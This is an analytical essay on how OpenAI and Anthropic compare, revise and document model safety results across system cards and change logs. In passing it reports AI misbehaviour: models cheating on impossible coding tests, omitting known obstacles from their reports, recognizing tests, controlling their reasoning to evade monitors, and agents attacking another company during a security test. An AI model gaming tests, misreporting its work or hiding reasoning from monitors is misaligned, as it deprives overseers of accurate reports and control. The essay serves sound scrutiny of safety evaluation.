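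However, OpenAI did not use the June update in every comparison. For HealthBench, it reused the May scores of GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant and listed no other older models. The reported 15.6-point gain on HealthBench Professional, the part of the test written for doctors' use, is therefore over the original GPT-5.5 Instant, and some of it may have come from the May or June update. The prompt-injection table includes the May update but not the June one. In the section on hallucinations, OpenAI reports roughly 60% fewer factual errors than "GPT-5.5 Instant" but does not specify which version.

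I doubt that OpenAI picked these baselines to make the results look better. Reusing an old health score takes less work than running the test again, and the content tests, where a hard comparison was most awkward, have the most complete table. But a reader who combines the results to conclude that the new model is safer than before on some tests, less safe on others and much better on health would be misled, because the results compare it with two different versions of the old model.

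The wording can also leave the direction of a change unclear. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Luna performed comparably to the June update "with the exception of gore", as it had about GPT-5.6 Sol. For Luna, the exception was an improvement, from the June update's 0.827 to 0.865.

### Terra, Astra and the cheaper models

Choosing a model to compare with GPT-6.1 Terra is harder than choosing one for Sol. The last model called Terra was GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper alternative to July's Sol. The number 6.1 suggests a link to GPT-6.1 Sol, and the document's title describes it as an addition to the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. Each comparison would be reasonable for a different purpose. A customer replacing GPT-5.6 Terra wants to know how the two Terras differ, while a customer thinking of switching from Astra to save money wants to know how Terra differs from Astra.

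Because Terra's documentation is an addendum to Astra's card, OpenAI can refer to that card for descriptions of tests and safeguards that haven't changed. The addendum still has sections on content safety, users under 18, jailbreaks, health, hallucinations and alignment, so it covers far more than the short GPT-5.1 addendum. But comparing Terra with Astra mixes the change from one generation to the next with the difference between a cheap model and an expensive one.

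In the September appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.985 on the test with severe biological threats, 1.3 points below GPT-6 Astra and 3.9 points above GPT-5.6 Luna. Because OpenAI printed all three scores, readers can see that Luna improved on its predecessor but was slightly weaker than the flagship.

The choice of baseline can also affect whether a model appears harder to supervise. OpenAI measured how often models showed signs in their written reasoning that they suspected a test. GPT-6 Sol did so in 4.76% of tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.83% for GPT-6 Astra. In another experiment, OpenAI told models to control the form or subject of their reasoning, an ability that could help a model hide its thoughts from a monitor. For reasoning of similar length, GPT-6 Sol succeeded 23.2% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. GPT-6 Sol was somewhat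 harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a comparison with GPT-6 Astra alone would have made its results look reassuring.

By November, OpenAI was using Astra as a baseline for Sol too, although Sol is a different and less expensive line of models. According to the system card's opening highlights, discussed in Mowshowitz's detailed commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both GPT-6.2 models were similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

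GPT-6.2 Sol's risk category for cyberattack capability is the same as GPT-6 Astra's but one higher than GPT-6 Sol's. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol High in September, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Eight weeks later, it rated GPT-6.2 Sol Critical, the highest category, at which a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. GPT-6 Astra had been rated Critical since its launch. Companies that had chosen Sol, the cheaper model, partly because it was less dangerous would need to know that its rating had risen.

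Mowshowitz also raises an objection that applies even when a model is compared with the right predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing that it was being tested. If newer models recognize tests more often, Mowshowitz argues, equal scores may mean that behavior outside tests has become worse. This is plausible, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it.

### Pro models and borrowed results

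Some models have no results of their own. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, critics complained that GPT-5.4 Pro, the strongest version, had no system card. The card published with the release covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. One reader objected that GPT-5.4 did have a card and linked to the one for Thinking, and the critics reworded their summary to clarify the distinction. The exchange shows how the names can confuse even an interested reader, who took the card for one GPT-5.4 model as covering the other.

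OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered the complaint publicly, but it explained its approach when it released the next Pro model. In the introduction to the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI writes that it generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for those of GPT-5.5 Pro. Pro is the same underlying model but uses parallel computation, which generally means working on several attempts at a problem at once. OpenAI tests Pro separately when it judges that this setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards required.

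This is a sensible rule for many content tests. A model that has learned to refuse hateful requests should usually refuse them with the Pro setting as well, and running every test twice would cost money for little new information. It is less convincing for dangerous capabilities, where extra attempts are the whole point. Suppose a model solves a difficult task in one attempt out of ten. If it makes eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

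1 − (1 − 0.1)⁸ ≈ 0.57

The Pro version wouldn't necessarily reach 57%, because it also has to recognize which attempt worked, and real attempts are not fully independent. But a score of 10% for the ordinary model would be a poor estimate of the Pro version's score. OpenAI's exception for settings that could materially affect risk covers this case in principle. Outsiders had no equivalent statement to rely on for GPT-5.4 Pro.

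OpenAI also reuses results between other models, and some of its reasons are stronger than others. It had good reason to skip one of three tests for Critical biological capability on the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had already scored below the threshold on the other two, and OpenAI decides the rating by majority, so the third result couldn't have changed it. OpenAI also skipped all the AI self-improvement tests for the August models. It reasoned that the new Sol was about as capable as the July version, which had been below High. This depends on a judgment about similarity, although OpenAI at least stated what it had skipped and why.

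For GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI skipped the Critical biology tests because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the lower threshold. A model that is worse at all of the easier tasks is unlikely to be dangerous at the harder ones. This inference is not certain, though, because the easier tests are mostly about laboratory troubleshooting, while some of the harder ones involve predicting how proteins behave.

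### From Luna to Luna

The best argument that changing names do little harm is that OpenAI often compares the right models anyway. In the October card, it compared GPT-6 Luna with the previous Luna model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which it had introduced in ChatGPT in August. GPT-6 Luna reportedly scored 0.904 on a test of sexual content for users under 18, down from 0.984 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The August card gives the same score for GPT-5.6 Luna. Because both models are in one table, readers can see the eight-point drop without an archive or any knowledge of OpenAI's naming history.

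Comparing GPT-6 Luna with a different predecessor would have hidden or reduced the fall in its score on that test. The original GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.888 in August, so Luna's 0.904 would have looked like a small improvement. The May and June updates scored 0.958 and 0.962, so a comparison with either would still have shown a fall, but a smaller one.

The size of the fall in the table is less certain than its direction. GPT-5.6 Luna's score is the same to three decimal places as in August, so OpenAI may have copied it instead of testing the model again. In that case, changes to the test could explain part of the difference. In September, OpenAI had already renamed not_unsafe to "safe completion rate" for its main content tests.

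Chance could also play a part. OpenAI introduced its tests for users under 18 in August and found no statistically significant differences between the new models and the GPT-5.5 versions, even though the score for eating disorders had risen by 17 points from the June update to GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests that can't distinguish a change that large from chance must be small or very noisy. Under the McNemar test that OpenAI used in May, a fall can be significant at the 5% level only if the newer model fails at least six prompts that the older one passed. Six is enough only if the newer model passes none that the older one failed (p = 2 ÷ 2⁶ ≈ 0.03). With one reply per prompt, an eight-point fall could therefore be significant only if the test had at least 75 prompts. In August, OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts.

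The fall still matters because 鲍 reports that OpenAI gave Luna to everyone on ChatGPT's free plan, and a possible decline in how it handles sexual content with teenagers deserves a follow-up test. 鲍's article describes the October card as a broad improvement, with better resistance to jailbreaks, more refusals of dangerous requests and less deception, but does not mention the under-18 result. Readers can easily find a regression in a like-for-like comparison if they read that row of the table.

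The choice of predecessor would matter less if OpenAI compared each new model with two older ones, the previous model with that name and the model that users are losing. The biology table in the September appendix comes close. It has separate columns for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra next to the two new models, and lacks only the month after "GPT-5.6 Sol".

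## System cards edited and moved after publication

OpenAI added the September biology table to a system card it had published nineteen days earlier, before two of the models in the table were on sale. It could do this because its system cards are now web pages, which it can extend, correct or move at any time. Readers benefit when a company corrects a wrong score, but they need to know about the correction because the old score may already appear in other reports.

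### The Deployment Safety Hub

OpenAI now keeps its system cards on the Deployment Safety Hub, the newer of its two hubs. The hub covers chat models, image generators and a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Its front page gives no opening date, but OpenAI had probably switched to it by March 2026, when GPT-5.3 Instant came out, because that model is missing from the list of cards on OpenAI's main safety page. In a copy of the page that ConductAtlas saved on 19 August, the list ends with GPT-5.3-Codex, and the page links to the hub.

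A single card can now have three parts. OpenAI's main website has an introduction to the GPT-5 card, about a dozen sentences on how the models work and why OpenAI treats one of them as High risk in biology. The full text is on the hub. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also offers a PDF.

On 3 August 2026, OpenAI added a passage to the web version of the GPT-5.6 system card about GPT-Red, an automated attacker it uses to test for prompt injection. The cover of OpenAI's PDF is dated 9 July, and anyone who downloaded it that month has a card without the passage. A citation of "the GPT-5.6 system card" could refer to either version.

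### Moving the o3 card

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025 with a PDF system card. OpenAI's web page from that day still exists, but its "Read the System Card" link now leads to the hub. A banner there warns that the system is no longer in production and links to the current card. This is an advantage of the web version, because a PDF saved in 2025 can't be updated to show that it is out of date.

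OpenAI's hub dates the o3 system card 1 March 2024, more than a year too early. That date would place the card before o1, the model that o3 replaced. OpenAI also moved its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers a tool for long research tasks, but that card has the same date on the hub as in OpenAI's original PDF, 25 February 2025.

The hub version of the o3 card closely follows the original PDF, OpenAI's *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025). The wording and scores match in the sections on refusals, jailbreaks, hallucinations and images. In later sections, a saved text copy of the hub page has only the captions for six tables that have numbers in the PDF. The live page may well show the numbers, since software that copies text from a website often loses tables. But a researcher working from the saved copy would miss the results on bias, the instruction hierarchy and image generation.

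OpenAI wrote that o3 and o4-mini performed "at parity" with GPT-4o when deciding which image requests to refuse. The PDF's table supports this only for unsafe requests, where both new models scored 0.98 and GPT-4o scored 0.96. For harmless requests, the system complied 86% of the time when GPT-4o decided, 64% when o4-mini did and 55% when o3 did.

The hub version also includes a section on the models' written reasoning that OpenAI marks as added on 24 April, presumably in 2025, eight days after the launch. The card therefore seems to have had two versions long before it moved, and readers cannot tell from the launch date alone which one a writer used.

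The original PDF is still on OpenAI's file server, but the launch page no longer links to it. Readers have to know the address already or find it in an older citation. OpenAI could delete the file without breaking any link on the launch page.

The old PDFs are worth keeping even where a newer score exists. In the GPT-4.5 card of February 2025, o1 answered 55% of the PersonQA questions correctly. In the o3 card seven weeks later, o1's accuracy was 47%. The o3 card includes OpenAI's usual warning that older models' scores may vary slightly, but comparing the two files shows that this score fell by eight points.

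### Notices and change logs

OpenAI has told readers about edits in several ways. It published the GPT-5.5 card on 23 April 2026 and, according to a notice on the card's introduction page, updated it the next day to add information about safeguards in the API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. Based on the notice, the edit appears to have added material rather than corrected a score, but the notice does not identify the new passages or link to the previous day's version.

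In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI put "Added August 3, 2026" directly before the new text. This is more useful to someone checking a quotation because it shows exactly where the card changed.

The card for GPT-6 Astra has a change log at the top. OpenAI made six entries in September 2026:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 September | Explained which alignment tests it had built after training, and added more on the tests' limitations |
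| 9 September | Renamed and revised the section on "metagaming", removed a chart and added examples |
| 22 September | Replaced Astra's HealthBench scores in the main text because the earlier tests were misconfigured |
| 22 September | Added the appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 22 September | Noted that it had updated some alignment tests, with Astra's results on the new versions in the appendix |
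| 29 September | Added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra |

Metagaming is OpenAI's term for a model reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, instead of just doing the task. In the revised section, OpenAI stresses that it can count only the cases where the model writes such reasoning down. A low rate could therefore mean either that the model rarely reasons this way or that it rarely writes the reasoning down.

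Two of the 22 September entries show a good and a less good way to handle changed results. For the alignment tests, OpenAI seems to have left the original results in the body of the card and put the new ones in the appendix, so readers have the model's scores on both the old and new tests. For HealthBench, OpenAI replaced the old values. The log doesn't include the old or new scores, or whether Astra's results went up or down. Someone who cited the first figure can learn that it was faulty, but can't use the card to check that they copied it correctly.

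OpenAI also removed a chart comparing metrics, explaining in the log that this was "to reduce confusion". That may be true, but readers can't judge it without seeing the chart. Adding the old values and a link to the previous version would have let readers check both changes and taken little effort.

### Edits without a notice

The first version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 system card, dated 27 February 2025, began its section on dangerous capabilities with the words "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI deleted the line hours later, "for reasons unclear". Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter post about the release, also noted that the sentence was missing from the card linked in the launch announcement, and provided the original file. OpenAI's web page for the card does not mention the change.

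OpenAI may have decided that the sentence was wrong or misleading. Interconnects argued that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model because it was the largest model ever available to the public. The deletion doesn't seem to reflect a new view of the risks, since the web page has the same four ratings as the first PDF: medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy.

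Still, the label matters because the version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published less than two months later applies to frontier models. In the original card, OpenAI justified the label by writing that GPT-4.5 added no new frontier capabilities and did worse than o1 on most of the dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI could have added a one-line notice explaining whether it had changed its assessment or only the wording.

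Scores can change in the same way. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the blog post in which OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it and then put it back with different numbers. By the next day it had changed some of them again:

| Score in the announcement | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 3 September, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 September |
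|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| FrontierMath, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

FrontierMath tests advanced mathematics, and ExploitBench tests the ability to attack software. Astra's own FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, so for a while its lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was almost twenty points instead of ten. Astra hallucinated about a third as often as Sol according to the first and last columns, but about a fifth as often according to the middle one.

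OpenAI told Forlini that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the test software and the run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. This variation could explain the two-point change in the hallucination rate, although that is half of Astra's total. It doesn't explain a drop of nearly ten points for Fable 5.1. Not every edit favored OpenAI's new model. The higher ExploitBench score made the older Sol look better, and two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on HealthBench Professional.

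Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common because developers are still settling the test setup in the last days before a launch. Chen would like companies to report what they changed about a test when they revise a score. OpenAI began doing this in the Astra card six days after the launch, but the card's log doesn't cover the blog post.

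### How outsiders detect an edit

Forlini relied on the Internet Archive, which had saved the announcement at least six times in three hours. Even with such unusually thorough coverage, the archive can't show exactly when OpenAI changed the numbers between the fifth copy, at 3:11 p.m., and the sixth, at 5:20 p.m. A page that fewer people visit may have no copies from the relevant day.

Hashes can be used to compare saved copies of a system card. The standard method, SHA-256, gives every file a 64-character hash. Soon after the GPT-4.5 launch, a user uploaded OpenAI's PDF of the card to Hugging Face, which displays the file's SHA-256 hash, beginning 54e6ef8e. Anyone with another copy can compute its hash, and a match would show that the two files are identical. But a hash can't show what differs between two files, or whether the upload is the version with the deleted sentence, so someone has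 to open the files to check.

Automatic comparison, often called a diff, shows what changed between versions. A program saves a page at regular intervals, splits the text into sentences and marks those that are new, missing or altered. ConductAtlas combines all three methods and adds a short summary of each change.

### Twenty alerts about the GPT-5 card

ConductAtlas (2026) started monitoring a page that it calls "OpenAI GPT-5 System Card" on 6 July 2026. By 30 September it had logged 20 changes, about one every four days. From the dates alone, OpenAI would seem to have been rewriting the card constantly a year after publishing it.

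ConductAtlas describes the first 15 changes, and none of them affected what OpenAI wrote about GPT-5. Eleven changed only the links to other articles at the bottom of the page, mostly under the heading "Keep reading". Two changed only the title at the top, and two changed both. ConductAtlas doesn't describe the remaining five, from 17 September on. Each altered one or two sentences, so they may be the same kinds of change.

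The words "GPT-5 System Card" disappeared from the saved text on 21 August, and after further changes they disappeared again on 9 September and came back the next day. It is more likely that the monitoring software included the page's title only some of the time than that OpenAI kept changing it.

The entry for 7 September shows how a false alarm arises. ConductAtlas counted 14 sentences before the change and 13 after it, with one sentence removed and one modified. In the "modified" sentence, OpenAI explains that it has no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm but is taking precautions anyway. The wording of that sentence is identical in both versions. The software had treated the sentence and the links below it as a single unit, so it counted a new link as a change to OpenAI's statement on biological risk.

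The "removed sentence" was a link to an article about the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked that company during a security test. After OpenAI published two newer articles, the oldest of the three links dropped off the list. ConductAtlas mentions the removal of "a security incident article" first in its summary, which makes the change sound more serious than it was. It also counts three replacement links, although one was already there.

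Other summaries have mistakes too. The entry for 19 August refers to an article from 29 August, ten days later. In ConductAtlas' *Version history* (2026) for the GPT-5.5 card, the entry for the same day gives the date as 29 July. Readers should therefore use the side-by-side text instead of the summary when both are available.

The GPT-5.5 log lists 11 changes between 9 July and 20 August, and again all of them concern links or the title. For someone who wants to know whether OpenAI has revised its safety information, all 26 changes described in the two logs are false alarms. Some of these changes are probably related, because seven of the dates appear in both logs. Comparing logs could help identify false alarms, since the website's layout is the likely cause when the same links change on several pages on the same day. A program that ignored the title and everything below the last sentence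 of the text would probably have raised none of these alarms.

Besides raising false alarms, ConductAtlas could miss real changes, because it followed only the short introduction on OpenAI's main website, not the full GPT-5 card on the hub. OpenAI could change every score in the full card without altering the monitored page. In April 2026, before ConductAtlas began monitoring GPT-5, OpenAI added a section to the full card. Monitoring the introduction would have revealed the addition only if OpenAI had mentioned it there, as it did with the update to the GPT-5.5 card.

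The timing of the copies also limits the method. ConductAtlas's dated copies of the OpenAI pages come from just after midnight UTC, which is about 8 p.m. Eastern time in summer. A copy of the Astra announcement from that hour on 3 September would have missed the first set of numbers. If the hallucination rate was still at 2% then, the log's first entry would have been 2%, and OpenAI would appear to have raised the rate to 4.2% the next day when it was restoring the original figure.

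### The "Load more" button

ConductAtlas also recorded a change to OpenAI's main safety page that did affect readers. On 19 August 2026, the page listed 14 system cards and addenda. The next version ConductAtlas logged, from 5 September, listed ten, followed by a "Load more" button. The four missing entries were the oldest: the o3 and o4-mini card, its two addenda on Codex and Operator (a tool that uses a web browser), and the GPT-4o addendum on image generation.

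ConductAtlas's summary calls this the "removal of several linked system cards". Most likely the four entries still appeared when a reader clicked the button, and the software recorded only what was visible without a click. The cards themselves were not affected, and shortening a list is a normal way to tidy a page. The list was already far out of date, since its newest entry was GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra two days earlier.

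The change made the o3 card slightly harder to find. A reader looking for it on the safety page now had to guess that it was behind the button, and programs that copy only visible text would no longer find the link. ConductAtlas rated the change "low severity", the same rating it gave to the rotating "Keep reading" links, so a subscriber who had learned to ignore low-severity alerts would have missed it.

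## How Anthropic and Google document model updates

Edits to Anthropic's system cards are easier to find. The company publishes each card as a PDF and usually adds a change log after the cover when it revises one. When it revised the Claude 4 card in 2025, the original file also stayed online at its own address. But the logs have gaps, and the cards have grown so long that finding the same test in two of them takes some effort.

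### The Claude Opus 4.1 addendum

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, less than three months after Claude Opus 4, and documented it in a 22-page addendum to the Opus 4 system card, which is more than 120 pages long. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic had to repeat its full tests for dangerous capabilities only if a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. Opus 4.1 did not meet that threshold, but Anthropic ran its automated tests anyway and published the scores next to those of Opus 4, which OpenAI did not do in its GPT-5.1 addendum.

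The results on harmful requests show why it helps to re-test the older model. Opus 4.1 gave a harmless reply 98.76% of the time. Anthropic's original Claude 4 card has 98.43% for Opus 4, which suggests that little changed. But Anthropic had since added policy areas and replaced some prompts, and for this release it tested only in English. Under the new conditions, Opus 4 scored 97.27%. In percentage points:

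98.76 − 98.43 = (98.76 − 97.27) + (97.27 − 98.43)

0.33 = 1.49 − 1.16

The model improved by about 1.5 points, with harmful replies falling by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. Most of this gain is hidden by the change of test, because comparing the new score with the May score would suggest that harmful replies fell by only about a fifth. The May card also has a row for Opus 4 with extra safeguards against biological misuse, and a reader who used that row would see no improvement, because its score of 98.76% is the same as the new one.

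Other comparisons in the addendum have no numbers. An early version of Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page where the company summarizes its cards, gave Opus 4 a score of 71% for preventing prompt injection attacks, or 89% with added safeguards (Anthropic (2025) called this an "attack prevention score"). The addendum reports only "very similar rates of susceptibility" for Opus 4.1.

Anthropic named some of the tests it skipped and gave reasons. It ran no trials with human participants because they take too many resources, and it gave low priority to saturated tests. It didn't repeat the testing by outside government partners because it considered the earlier results still relevant. It also skipped a set of AI research tasks and a staff survey for this minor release.

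However, Anthropic dropped three of the May card's safety tests without naming them. One covered ambiguous requests, another covered conversations over several turns, and the third was StrongReject, the jailbreak benchmark that OpenAI also used. Anthropic said only that its safety testing was "abridged". Two biology tests are also missing, one on virology questions with images and one on knowledge about biological weapons. Anthropic may have dropped them because they were saturated, but it did not list the tests it dropped for that reason.

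Like OpenAI, Anthropic mixed old and new scores for the older model, Opus 4, without labeling them. Several of Opus 4's results on AI research tasks are identical to those in the May card, including a 72.65-fold speedup of one program. But its score on a set of creative biology questions rose from 0.45 to 0.47, a change well within the margin of error.

### Correcting the Claude 4 card

Anthropic used two footnotes in the addendum to correct errors in the May card. One error concerned programming tasks that Anthropic had deliberately made impossible. A model can admit that it is stuck, or it can cheat, for example by writing code that returns the answer a test expects. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4 cheated in 5% of cases when told not to, but the correct figure was 19%. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic had reported 10%, and the correct figure was 7%.

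The correction affects the comparison with Opus 4.1, which cheated 18% of the time. That rate is more than three times the original figure of 5% but about the same as the corrected figure of 19%.

Anthropic published the right numbers on 5 August but did not correct the Claude 4 card until 2 September. Anthropic's revised card has the new figures in the table and a change-log entry that points to the addendum. But the caption under the table still describes the old results. According to the caption, the instruction not to cheat reduced cheating "by over 9×" for Opus 4 and 4.5× for Sonnet 4. Both models cheated 51% of the time without the instruction, so the corrected reductions are:

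Opus 4: 51 ÷ 19 ≈ 2.7

Sonnet 4: 51 ÷ 7 ≈ 7.3

The caption names Opus 4 as the better model on this test, but the table above it shows that Sonnet 4 was better.

The other footnote was about a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic had shown incorrect scores for two of the criteria. The September change log does not mention this error, and the caption under the chart still gives a reason for a drop in one of the two scores.

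Adding the log also moved the section on cheating from page 76 to page 77, so citing a section number is safer than citing a page. Small shifts like this can also make monitoring software less reliable. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) counts 251 modified sentences after a revision in July 2026. Its summary mentions a new change log and many changes to spacing, punctuation and page layout.

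### What the later change logs record

Anthropic's later logs are more detailed, sometimes down to a single word. Many of the corrections concern the inputs behind a score (the model, test, grader and settings) and not the score itself:

| Input | Card | What Anthropic corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Charts in three sections were labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable" |
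| Test | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | A chart showed scores on the public questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, instead of the semi-private ones |
| Grader | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | The card described a grading change that Anthropic had not yet made when it produced the scores |
| Settings | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | The model's best result on a business simulation came at "high" effort, not "max" |
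| Settings | Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | A model with a stated limit of one million tokens (pieces of text) had no limit |

The Opus 4.5 correction is the most serious of these. Anthropic had stated that it trained the model only on the benchmark's public training questions, but it had also used the public test questions. Scores on those test questions would therefore have been a poor measure of the model's ability. The corrected chart shows scores on questions that Anthropic had not used in training. The Opus 4.8 entry is a minor fix, but Anthropic printed both the old and the new wording, so a reader can understand the change without finding the earlier file.

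A good log can also help readers distinguish a corrected mistake from a change of opinion. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic changed the alignment risk rating in the Fable 5 card's summary from "low" to "very low". Alignment risk is the risk that a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. The rest of the card already used "very low", and Anthropic explained in the log that the summary was wrong. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Without the log, a reader comparing quotations from June, July and August could conclude that Anthropic had changed its mind twice.

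Some edits reflect changes to the product. Fable 5 came out on 9 June with safeguards that made it less useful for building competing AI models. Anthropic wrote in the original card, quoted in a Hacker News discussion, that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Two days later, the company changed the safeguards so that an older model answers such requests, and rewrote the card to match. The log lists the affected sections and the removal of a footnote on how the first version affected alignment. It does not reprint the footnote or the original description, so someone studying how Fable 5 behaved in its first two days would need the earlier file.

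### The missing entry in the safety policy's history

A dispute in May 2025 shows that a change log can omit something important even when the company has published the full record. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic divided risk into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The company later released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections.

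In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Lovely (2025) objected that Anthropic had not kept this promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also pointed to Anthropic's website, which lists the policy's earlier versions and describes the major changes.

The descriptions on the main history page did not mention that Anthropic had dropped the promise, but the page linked to a redline (a PDF that marks the differences between versions) that discussed the change. Lovely added this to the article after publication. Anthropic also pointed out that its current policy defines capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise was more specific because it also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model is getting close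 to a threshold.

Whether Anthropic broke the promise is debatable. It had determined only that it could not rule out Opus 4 needing ASL-3 protections, and one reader asked whether that meant the commitment technically still held. The word "quietly" in the title is also a little unfair, because Anthropic had published a marked-up comparison. But most readers of a version history will read the summary and not the comparison, so a company that drops a commitment should mention it in the summary. Anthropic's spokesperson stressed that the board must approve changes to the policy, which makes changes harder to adopt but doesn't help the public notice them.

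### Following a test through the long cards

The Fable 5 card has 319 pages, about two and a half times as many as the Claude 4 card from thirteen months earlier. It still includes most of the main safety tests from 2025: single harmful requests, harmless requests, child safety, political bias, malicious coding and prompt injection. It also includes tests of multi-turn conversations, which Anthropic had left out of the Opus 4.1 addendum. StrongReject and the test with ambiguous requests don't have their own headings.

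Anthropic kept three automated biology tests from 2025, which cover planning how to obtain a virus, answering virology questions with images, and getting past DNA safety checks. Its list of what it measured for Fable 5 doesn't include creative biology or a set of short computational tasks. Anthropic doesn't explain the change in the list, but may have done so in one of the cards in between. Anthropic also moved a test on reading scientific figures from the section on dangerous capabilities to the one on general capabilities.

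Even a test that carries over may not have been run on the final model. Anthropic ran the three automated biology tests on an earlier version trained without the usual refusals. It expected the final model to have similar abilities but did not compare the two directly.

The successor card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, also keeps much of the cyberattack testing. Its summary gives four cyberattack tests as examples. Three of them (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147) are in the June card, but the fourth, ExploitGym, is not in that card's table of contents. The June card also used CyberGym, which is not among the September examples, though Anthropic may not have dropped it.

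Anthropic helps readers find tests by keeping much of the same structure from card to card. These section numbers come from the June table of contents and from references in Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026):

| Test | Section in the Fable 5 card | Section in later cards |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 4.2 | 4.2 (Sonnet 5, Opus 5) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 4.3.1 | 4.3.1 (Sonnet 5, Opus 5) |
| Disordered eating | 4.3.2 | 4.3.2 (Sonnet 5, Opus 5) |
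| Harmful coding requests | 5.1.1 | 5.1.1 (Haiku 5.5) |
| Harmful computer use | 5.1.2 | 5.1.2 (Haiku 5.5) |
| Prompt injection, outside benchmark | 5.2.1 | 5.2.1 (Haiku 5.5) |
| Misleading users | 6.2.3.1.3 | 6.4.3 (Sonnet 5, Opus 5), 6.2.3 (Sonnet 5.5) |
| Honesty under pressure | 6.3.3.3 | 6.5.2 (Sonnet 5), 6.3.2.2 (Sonnet 5.5) |

The alignment tests move between sections more than the others do, and sections with the same number may not cover the same tests. In June, section 5.2.1 covered a benchmark for tool use, but the October section for Haiku 5.5 also covers coding and operating a computer.

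Anthropic now publishes separate Risk Reports that cover all its current models and safeguards, and uses each system card to explain how one new model changes the latest report. Someone who wants the full argument for why Fable 5 is safe enough to release needs both the Risk Report and the model's system card, much as readers of OpenAI's addenda need the earlier cards.

### Fable and Mythos

OpenAI used the name GPT-5.6 Sol for two models, whereas Anthropic gave one model two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, depending on its safeguards. Fable 5 is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic tested one or the other depending on the question, and says in the system card that it notes throughout which one it used. Some charts were still wrongly labeled.

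For some tests, it matters little which model is tested. Anthropic ran its main alignment tests on Mythos 5, and its launch announcement reasoned that Fable 5 would behave similarly because they share the same underlying model. Anthropic also investigated Fable 5 with the safeguards on, which is a sensible check.

When Fable 5's filters detect a risky request in Anthropic's apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyberattack tasks, and well below Mythos 5. A Fable 5 score measures what the public can do with the product, while a Mythos 5 score measures what the model could do if someone got past the filters or stole it. Readers comparing Fable 5 with a later model need to know which of these the later model's score measures.

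A card can also stay online after access to the product is suspended. According to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software company Bike4Mind, access to both models was suspended on 12 June after a US export-control order, but their card stayed online. Anthropic corrected it thirteen days later. Bike4Mind also notes that the card has a permanent web address that redirects to the PDF. In May 2025, Willison had linked directly to the Claude 4 card's file because there seemed to be no permanent page for it. If Anthropic also keeps the older PDFs online, readers can get both the latest version and one that won't change. A permanent address that led to a list of every version would be better still.

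### The Transparency Hub

The Transparency Hub could be the short companion that a 319-page card needs. It has a summary of each model in a fairly standard form, with links to the full cards. But Anthropic chooses different safety tests for different models. In the version dated 2 October 2026, these are the main topics for the three models of the 5.5 generation:

| Model | Safety topics in the summary |
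|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Disordered eating, attempts to escape a sandbox |
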